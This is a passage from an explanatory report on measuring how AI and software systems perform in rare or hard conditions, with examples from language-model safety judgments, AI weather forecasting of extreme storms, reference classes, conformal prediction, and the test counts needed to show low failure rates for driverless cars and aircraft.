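In *BoardSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether language models can judge if an operation is safe for a particular circuit board. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for one Arduino board that accepts up to 16 volts but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of another. The models had to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information" in 298 scenarios based on manufacturers' documents.

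The table shows results for six models that received the board's rules and had to explain their reasoning in four steps. Gemma-3-12B had the best overall score.

| Type of scenario | Number | Accuracy of the six models | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates a documented limit | 113 | 66.4–84.1% | 77.0% |
| Well within the limits | 58 | 20.7–91.4% | 86.2% |
| Explicitly permitted by the manufacturer | 24 | 16.7–79.2% | 66.7% |
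| Same operation on two different boards | 32 | 43.8–81.3% | 81.3% |
| Slightly inside or outside a limit | 30 | 46.7–66.7% | 63.3% |
| Underspecified (a decisive fact is missing) | 41 | 0–19.5% | 19.5% |
| All scenarios | 298 | 46.3–69.1% | 69.1% |

Gemma-3-12B recognised that a decisive fact was missing in only 8 of the 41 underspecified scenarios (20%). Its accuracy on the other scenarios was 77%. If half of users' questions were underspecified, its overall accuracy would fall to about 48%.

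The models answered "insufficient information" in at most 4% of scenarios, although this was the right answer in 13.8%. All six models failed on the same 27 scenarios, and 26 of those were underspecified.

The high scores on violations also overstate some models' ability to recognize them, because those models tended to answer "unsafe" whatever the question. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest accuracy on violations, 84.1%, but correctly approved only 25.9% of operations that were well within the limits. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get every violation right and score 48.3% overall, more than the lowest-scoring model.

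Yang and colleagues tested whether models could tell safe from unsafe with pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail. In one set, each pair had a value 5% below the limit in one scenario and 5% above it in the other. Gemma-3-12B was right in 63.3% of these scenarios, but it got both scenarios right in only 4 of 15 pairs.

Only 41 scenarios were underspecified, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on them is wide, from about 10% to 34%. All six models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The results show that a model can perform much worse in a specific condition than it does on average, but they are poor evidence of how often a leading model would fail to notice missing information.

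### Rarity and unfamiliar mechanisms

Most of these studies measured a gap without testing its cause. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the cause by removing strong storms from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet. They trained several versions on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another lacked every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, a third version had the same amount of data removed at random but kept the strong storms.

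All three versions forecast global weather about equally well. The team tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without them barely predicted central pressures below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

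Rarity was only part of the explanation. The training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. When the team removed only one ocean basin's strong cyclones from the training data, the model could still forecast intensification there because it had learned from similar cyclones in other basins.

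*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the highest amount recorded there in the training data. GraphCast still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The team suspected that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere, so they capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours and trained it further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, but its global accuracy over 72 test forecasts barely changed.

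In both experiments, the models had nearly identical average scores, but only some could forecast the extreme event. To identify those models in advance, a forecaster would need to know whether each model's training data contained comparable events with the same physical cause.

Even a similar storm in the training data may not be enough for an accurate forecast. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms outside the tropics that each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute the low predictions partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out intense local rain.

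More examples of the same kind may not solve the problem of missing information. If a tumour is not visible on a mammogram, a better image reader cannot find it, so doctors would need another test or an earlier follow-up. If a voltage is missing from a language model's input, the model can request it, but only if it detects the omission.

### When average skill carried over

Average skill is a better guide to performance in a hard condition when that condition depends on the same processes as ordinary cases. A tropical cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare, whereas its intensity depends more on processes near its core. In Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted their paths about as well as the version trained on all the data, but failed to predict their intensity.

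Newer models show a similar split. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted cyclone locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer to the reference data.

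A model's rank can also carry over from average to extreme weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the European Centre's high-resolution model after applying the same statistical correction to each. The ranking changed little as the threshold rose from moderate extremes to records, and GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. The ranking measures how much useful information a forecast contains after correction, so a high-ranking model's uncorrected forecasts may still be inaccurate.

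A model with a worse average can also do better in hard conditions. In tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI ensembles ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast scored about 19% worse than the physics-based ensemble on two-day forecasts across all wind speeds, but 19% and 16% better, respectively, on record winds.

Developers can also train models directly for the hard condition. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its average error in a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble. Its average error in wind speed three days ahead was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised US hurricane model.

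Rapid intensification, the most dangerous change, remained difficult to predict. It occurs when a cyclone's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Alet and colleagues scored these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. WeatherNext Cyclones raised the best score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, but a score of 0.5 still means as many false alarms and misses combined as correct warnings.

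## Deciding which population a situation belongs to

Researchers have to decide which cases belong to a hard condition before they can measure performance in it. Weather researchers had to define a heat record before they could score forecasts of one. Engineers who want the failure rate for a particular drive must likewise choose which past drives to compare it with, and that choice can change the estimated rate by a factor of 100 or more.

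### One drive, several failure rates

Suppose a car with the automated braking system is about to go down a wet hill at dusk. The trip is a drive, a drive at dusk, and a drive at dusk on this wet hill. The engineers might have these records:

| Population | Encounters with obstacles | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drives | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Drives at dusk | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
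| Drives at dusk on this wet hill | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Each rate is correct for its own population, and the trip belongs to all three. When someone applies a population's failure rate to a particular case, that population is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic statement of the problem, that an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result".

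Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that is probably driving at dusk, because four encounters on the hill are too few to give a reliable rate. But the rule doesn't determine which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the system fails in 1% of encounters at dusk and 0.2% of encounters on wet hills, and has had no encounters on wet hills at dusk. The failure rate for the combination could be below both figures or far above them. Reichenbach thought no formal rule could settle such a case and the only remedy was to gather data on the overlap.

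Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. Hájek separates the metaphysical question of whether the drive has a single true probability of failure from the practical question of which probability should guide a decision. Hájek answers the first by arguing that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so the drive has one probability of failure given that it is at dusk and another given that it is on the wet hill, and the two do not conflict. The practical question remains open.

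*A Unifying Perspective* argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It treats probabilities as predictions from models, whose quality people can judge. That helps when there are enough outcomes to judge the predictions against, but a hill with four recorded encounters has too few.

### When to stop dividing

Narrower classes resemble the case at hand more closely but contain less data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. Similarly, no past drive had exactly the same sun angle, tyre wear, traffic and pedestrian's coat as tonight's, so engineers who require an exact match have no data from which to calculate a failure rate.

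According to Roth and Tolbert, the philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a reference class should be divided until it is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability of the outcome. If the braking system fails equally often in low sun for red and blue cars, there is no reason to separate them by color.

Engineers can't confirm homogeneity just by searching the data for differences. Suppose the system failed in 3 of 100 low-sun encounters, and the engineers split them in half by an irrelevant feature, such as whether the car's serial number is odd or even. All three failures will fall in the same half about 24% of the time. If they try ten irrelevant features, the chance that at least one appears to explain every failure is about 94%.

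Cases are better grouped by what would cause the system to fail. Low sun, the exit of a dark tunnel and an oncoming car's headlights look different, but each can flood a camera with light. Two drives on the same wet road with the sun at the same height look alike in a weather log, but the camera faces the glare only if the sun is ahead of the car. The cyclone experiments by Sun and colleagues fit this pattern, since the AI model seemed to learn only from storms with the same physical cause.

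Engineers may be wrong about the cause, but they can test their explanation by using it to predict something new. If glare causes the failures, the system should also fail more often at tunnel exits, and a lens hood should reduce failures in low sun. If neither happens, they have no good reason to group those cases together.

### How engineers divide the operating environment

Engineers usually start with a standard list of attributes. The international standard ISO 34503 has three top-level categories, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026): scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes the type of road, environmental conditions include weather and light, and dynamic elements include other road users. ASAM's OpenODD format has almost the same categories. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design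 Domain* (2025) explains that defined boundaries let engineers measure how much of the domain their tests cover.

An operational design domain is a set of statements about these attributes. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a system that may operate only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. A computer can check whether each statement is true at a given time and place.

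The standards do not settle how finely to divide each attribute. Shakeri notes that some include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while others omit it as too detailed. Dividing ten attributes into five levels each produces nearly 9.8 million combinations, so a test of 100,000 encounters could cover at most about 1% of them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the conditions from data, although recorded data may contain few examples of rare conditions.

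A list of permitted conditions also omits how often they occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore models the domain as a set of situations, each with a probability. Engineers building such a model must account for correlations between attributes. If the sun is low in 2% of encounters and the road is wet in 20%, multiplying the two gives 0.4% for both together, but the actual share might be only 0.1% because rain clouds usually hide the sun.

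Even a valid statistical claim about safety can be of little use without information about the environment. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in a paper on measuring the safety of automated vehicles, imagine a car that drives one mile without a collision from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m., through crowds and traffic. A standard calculation would use that mile to set an upper limit on the car's fatality rate, and the limit would be the same if the car had driven the route at 3 a.m. on empty streets. Weng and colleagues propose that safety claims state both the domain in which a car is safe and how safe it is there.

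### Whether a test suite resembles the road

A test suite is representative if its mix of conditions matches the mix in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) measures the mismatch with total variation distance. For each condition, engineers take the difference between its share of the suite and its share on the road, ignoring the sign. They add up these differences and halve the total. A distance of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no conditions in common. At a distance of 0.05, any group of conditions has a share of the suite within five percentage points of its share on the road.

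The calculation depends on the mix on the road, which engineers know only from limited observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start with a baseline estimate of the mix, give it the same weight as a chosen number of observations, and update it with data. They repeat the calculation with different weights and report the range of distances. A wide range means engineers need more data from the road.

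Their worked example has five attributes with two levels each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which gives 32 combinations. The suite has 1,600 artificial scenarios and deliberately includes extra cases of bad weather, urban roads, night, heavy traffic and low speed. The team reports a distance between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they interpret to mean that the suite is highly representative.

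That result probably follows from how the example was constructed. The distance roughly doubles each time the weight on the baseline doubles, as it would if the "road" data were the suite's own 1,600 scenarios plus a small contribution from the baseline. The suite would then mostly be compared with itself. The distance between the suite and the baseline mix, calculated from the probabilities and extra weights given in the paper, is about 0.11, more than 40 times the team's central figure of 0.0023. The example therefore shows how the method works, but it isn't evidence that a suite with so many extra hard cases is representative.

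Even a correctly measured distance is a poor guide to how well a suite tests a rare condition. If low sun on wet roads makes up 0.1% of encounters, a suite that omits it but otherwise matches the mix of conditions on the road has a distance of just 0.001. A suite in which it makes up half of the scenarios has a distance of about 0.5, but gives a far better estimate of the failure rate in low sun. Engineers can still reweight the second suite's results to get an average for the road, but reweighting can't supply data on a condition the first suite never tested.

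### What statistics can guarantee for one case

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance. Engineers set aside 999 stops that the model did not train on, measure its error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 2 metres, they give each new prediction a range of 2 metres either way.

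The range will contain the true stopping distance at least 95% of the time. The new stop's error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. This holds regardless of the physics of braking or the quality of the model, although a poor model produces a wider range. It holds only if the new stop comes from the same population as the other 999.

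The 95% is an average over that population. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses such ranges to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients.

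Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for someone with their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues review proofs that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. When features such as age or sun angle vary continuously, a new case's exact combination has almost certainly never occurred before. Stopping distance might jump at exactly that sun angle, and no finite set of tests at other angles can rule this out. A method whose guarantee must hold for every possible data distribution therefore has to give ranges of infinite average length.

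The problem is easier if engineers can assume that stopping distance changes gradually with sun angle, because stops at 9 and 11 degrees are then informative about a stop at 10. With enough data, they can get close to the right coverage at each angle. But the guarantee then depends on their knowledge of how the car and camera behave.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Demanding 99.5% coverage overall is a simple way to meet it, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, the error rate there is at most 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better. For groups as rare as low sun on wet roads, with a share of 0.1%, the overall coverage would have to be 99.995%. That takes at least 19,999 held-out stops, and the resulting range would probably be too wide to use.

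### Guarantees for chosen groups

The task becomes feasible if engineers name a limited number of groups in advance. They can then calibrate each group separately, so that only low-sun stops set the range for low sun. With 100 such stops, they would use the 96th smallest error for 95% coverage. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) proves that this kind of guarantee still holds when the groups' shares change, as long as behaviour within each group stays the same. The low-sun range would therefore still be valid for a delivery fleet that often drives in low sun, provided its low-sun stops resemble those in the test.

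But each group needs its own data. A finite range with 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases, and one with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999, so 100 low-sun stops are far too few for 99.9%. Groups may also overlap, as dusk and wet roads do. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulations with four overlapping groups, two specialised methods achieved accurate coverage in each group and ordinary conformal prediction did worse.

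Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, offer a guarantee for most neighbourhoods of similar cases. Ordinary conformal prediction limits the average error rate, while their main method limits the average of the squared error rate across neighbourhoods, so the few with very high error rates count more heavily. Estimating a squared rate normally takes repeated observations of the same case, which engineers rarely have. Lee and Ren avoid this need by choosing neighbourhoods at random and using pairs of cases to estimate how often both predicted ranges miss the true values.

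With a target of 10%, their guarantee implies that the error rate is below 20% in at least three-quarters of neighbourhoods. A stricter version, which limits the cubed error rate, raises that share to seven-eighths. Both improve on a single average, but a rare hazard could still fall in one of the remaining neighbourhoods. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) extends another relaxed guarantee, based on weighted averages, to data with more complex structure.

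Roth and Tolbert address a related problem, in which a model predicts a probability for each case. They describe methods that make the model's average prediction match the observed rate in many reference classes at once, but these methods need more data as the rarest class becomes rarer.

The same approach can resolve disagreements between models. Suppose one model gives a group of drives a 1% chance of failure and another gives them 10%. Those drives form a new reference class, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. Engineers correct that model and repeat the process until the two rarely disagree. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two models within five percentage points of each other in 95% of cases. That level of agreement could be very useful to a hospital that predicts readmissions, but it is much less useful for a braking system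 with a failure limit of 0.2% and a dangerous condition that makes up 0.1% of encounters.

### Letting conditions inform each other

Suppose the braking system fails in 3 of 100 low-sun encounters and in 0.1% of all encounters. Engineers could estimate its low-sun failure rate as 3%, using only the low-sun data, or as 0.1%, treating all conditions as the same. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between by combining the low-sun data with what engineers expect based on other conditions. The low-sun data count for more as they accumulate.

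A common method uses a beta prior, a starting belief described by two numbers, *a* and *b*. These act like *a* failures and *b* successes that engineers had already seen before the test:

*estimated failure rate = (a + failures) ÷ (a + b + cases)*

With a prior of (1, 999), the estimate is 4 ÷ 1,100, or 0.36%. With a prior of (0.01, 9.99), it is 3.01 ÷ 110, or 2.7%. Both priors have an average failure rate of 0.1% and the test results are the same, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than seven.

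The difference comes from how similar the engineers assume the conditions are. The prior (1, 999) gives the overall rate the weight of 1,000 earlier cases and implies that failure rates typically vary between conditions by about 0.1 percentage points. The prior (0.01, 9.99) gives it the weight of only ten cases and implies a variation of about one percentage point. An engineer who expects glare to blind the camera would have good reason to reject the first prior, which assumes that low sun is very similar to the other conditions.

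The low-sun results alone are weak evidence about which prior is better. Exactly three failures in 100 cases are about four times as likely under (0.01, 9.99) as under (1, 999). Engineers can learn more by comparing many conditions. If failure rates across 50 well-tested conditions vary widely, and by more than chance would explain, a prior that assumes the conditions are closely similar is wrong.

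Partial pooling usually reduces the total error across a set of estimates, because some conditions look unusually good or bad only by chance. But it also lowers the estimated risk for a condition that really is dangerous. Engineers can limit this problem by pooling conditions that share a cause of failure. For example, it would be better to pool low sun with tunnel exits and oncoming headlights than with dry roads at noon.

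### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation. Engineers choose attributes such as weather and time of day, and every combination becomes a situation with its own count of successes and failures. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the evidence between them. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure happened and a 20% chance that it was dry, the method adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to produce an overall figure.

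The team first tried the method on a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, though they were less certain for rare situations. The team then tested an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The table shows how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | CUBICS estimate |
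|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The 95% range for the fog figure is roughly 10% to 44%, and even the top of that range is well below the overall detection rate. The true uncertainty may be greater, because several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image. These results are also for single images, and a car that misses someone in one image may still detect that person in time to stop. The detection rate also gives equal weight to a distant, half-hidden pedestrian and a close, fully visible one.

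The overall CUBICS figure is 65.3%, the same as the pooled one, because the team weighted the situations by their frequency in the same data. But its uncertainty score is 21 times as high as the pooled score. The pooled calculation treats all 24,650 cases as evidence about a single rate. CUBICS also accounts for the lack of data in some situations and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

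CUBICS does not use partial pooling. It starts the estimate for each situation with one assumed success and one assumed failure, regardless of the results in other situations. For fog at dawn or dusk, this raises the estimated detection rate from the raw 22.7% to 25%. Starting from the overall rate of 65.3% instead would give an estimate of about 36% if that rate counted as ten cases, and 58% if it counted as 100. Keeping the situations separate prevents good performance in clear weather from hiding poor performance in fog, but the estimate for a situation with very little data then depends on an arbitrary starting point. For example, the detector missed the only truck in fog at night, and CUBICS estimated its detection rate there as 33%.

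Mislabelled conditions can also distort estimates for rare situations. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day results into that situation would raise its estimate from 25% to about 51%. The calculated uncertainty would fall, because the situation would appear to have 64 cases instead of 22. A weather classifier with 99% accuracy could therefore be too unreliable for assigning results to situations.

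Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers use the separate estimates to decide where to collect more data or restrict the system's use. They acknowledge that the number of situations grows rapidly as engineers add attributes, which leaves many with little or no data. The overall estimate also omits any situation that engineers have not defined.

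## How many tests a rare hazard needs

Engineers who keep separate results for each operating condition soon run short of data on the rare ones. The number of cases they need depends on the failure rate they want to demonstrate. Showing a rate below 0.1% in low sun on wet roads takes about 3,000 such cases without a failure, and the rates that aviation requires are too low for any feasible test to demonstrate. Several methods can reduce the number of tests, but each replaces the missing tests with an assumption.

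### Tests without a failure

Suppose the braking system fails in a fraction *r* of its encounters in low sun on wet roads. It succeeds in any one of them with probability 1 − *r*, and in *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers often ask for a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *r* would achieve it only 5% of the time. If their system achieves it, they claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *r*. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of tests:

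*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)*

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also works in reverse, so *n* cases without a failure show a failure rate below about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Failure rate to rule out in low sun | Low-sun cases needed, with no failures | Random encounters needed if low sun has a share of 0.1% |
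|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 30 million |

Even if the system had succeeded in all 100 low-sun cases in the original test, engineers could claim only that its low-sun failure rate was below about 3%, which is 30 times the overall rate. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 low-sun cases, or about 3 million random encounters. Because the number of low-sun cases in a random sample varies, they would need about 3.09 million encounters to be 95% sure of getting enough. If they could stage low-sun encounters on a test track, they would need only about a thousandth as many tests.

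The number of cases needed also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. Showing 0.1% would take 693 low-sun cases at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

A confidence level describes how demanding the test is, not the probability that a system that passed is safe. If a company tests 1,000 designs whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, about 50 will pass at 95% confidence.

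A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true low-sun failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/58 of the limit. Engineers who expect a failure rate only slightly below the limit should therefore plan a longer test that allows some failures.

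### More conditions and some failures

Each operating condition needs its own cases. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, engineers need 2,995 cases per condition, or about 150,000 staged cases for 50 conditions. If they rely on random encounters instead, they have to keep testing until the rarest condition has 2,995 cases, by which time the common ones will have more than enough.

Testing more conditions also gives poor results more chances to pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all 50 claims are true together, engineers can allow each one only a 0.1% chance of passing wrongly. That raises the requirement to 6,905 cases per condition, or about 345,000 in total. Testing every combination of ten attributes with five levels each would require about 29 billion cases, even with only 95% confidence in each combination separately.

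Failures during testing raise the number further. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, engineers need 2,995 cases if none fail, about 4,740 if one fails, 6,290 if two fail and 16,960 if ten fail. If the system has failed in 3 of 100 low-sun cases, they can claim only that its failure rate in low sun is below about 7.6%.

These figures apply when engineers decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan for 2,995 cases, see one failure, and only then extend the test to 4,742. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% can now pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 cases or one failure in all 4,742, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

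Engineers may instead find the cause of the failure and fix it, but then the earlier successes belong to a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the software could become. Engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the new version for a long time without a failure, unless they have other evidence that the change was harmless.

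### What the count assumes

The formula treats each case as independent. Suppose engineers collect 3,000 low-sun encounters by driving past 100 obstacles on each of 30 evenings. If the glare on a given evening makes the system either succeed every time or fail every time, they have only 30 independent results. Thirty successes show a failure rate below about 10%, while 3,000 independent successes would show one below about 0.1%. Repeated decisions about the same obstacle are even more closely related, so engineers who count every camera frame as a test will greatly overstate their evidence.

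The system must also stay the same throughout the test and afterwards. Developers of driverless cars update their software regularly, so a long test may span several versions. Combining results from different versions is reasonable only if there is evidence that no update made low-sun performance worse.

Finally, the test cases must resemble the conditions of use. Staging 2,995 encounters with a foam dummy on clean asphalt provides little evidence of how the braking system will respond to a pedestrian in a dark coat on a worn road where wet tar lines reflect the sun.

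### Rates too low to test

An aircraft would have to fly 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show directly, by the rule of three, that it meets the limit of one such failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 342,000 years to do this.

Two NASA researchers made this case for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With ten copies running continuously, engineers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

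The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that averages one failure per billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They argue that an engineer may build a system this reliable without being able to demonstrate its reliability by testing.

Faster testing helps with systems that receive few inputs in normal use, because the number of inputs tested matters more than the hours spent testing. A system that handles one input a day could accumulate centuries of use in a short test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, engineers would wait about 1.3 years on average for a failure in such a system. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second of a flight, so running one test every tenth of a second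 saves no time.

Extrapolating from how software improves as developers remove faults also leads to impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six stages of repair. According to the trend, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

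Another approach is to combine two systems so that both must fail before an accident happens. If each fails in 0.1% of encounters and their failures are independent, both will fail in one in a million encounters. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately designed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

In the braking example, suppose each system fails in 50% of low-sun encounters and about 0.05% of others, and that their failures are independent within each condition. Both will fail together in 25% of low-sun encounters. Low sun makes up 0.1% of all encounters, so joint failures in low sun alone occur in one of every 4,000 encounters, which is 250 times the joint failure rate calculated from their average failure rates.

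Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that a program that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one, if the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure must either see a billion hours without one or have strong reasons to trust the program before the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, acknowledges the same difficulty.

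Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The company would need many more miles to show an improvement. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a difference at 95% confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years, and a larger fleet would finish sooner but still have to drive the same total distance. An improvement of 5% would require 215 billion miles.

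More frequent events need less testing. Kalra and Paddock find that 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would match the rate of reported crashes. But a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, because the two can have different causes.

All these distances are for the overall rate. If low sun on wet roads accounts for 0.1% of miles, showing a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles in that condition would take about 275 billion miles of ordinary driving, nearly a tenth of the distance Americans drive in a year. The company could justify a higher limit if human drivers also do worse in glare, but even a limit ten times as high would require 27.5 billion miles.

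### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have checked the design, run simulations, or built a simple backup that brings the car to a stop. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results by updating a prior, as partial pooling does.

Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which engineers state a design goal, their confidence that the system meets it, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after testing.

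If there are no failures, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. Either the system only just meets its goal, or its failure rate is just above the limit, where tests have the most trouble detecting the problem. Let *g* be the goal, *r* the limit and *c* the engineers' prior confidence that the system meets the goal. After *n* tests without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than the limit is at least:

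*c(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ]*

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to the human death rate used by Kalra and Paddock. If a company starts out 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the ordinary calculation. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles.

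Higher prior confidence reduces the number of tests needed because the odds have to rise by less. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so tests that slightly more than double the odds are enough. Starting from 10%, the tests have to multiply the odds by 171.

The table applies the same formula to the braking system, with a limit of 0.1% in low sun and a goal of 0.001%.

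| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal in low sun | Low-sun cases needed for 95% confidence in the limit, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,190 |
| 50% | about 2,970 |
| 90% | about 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

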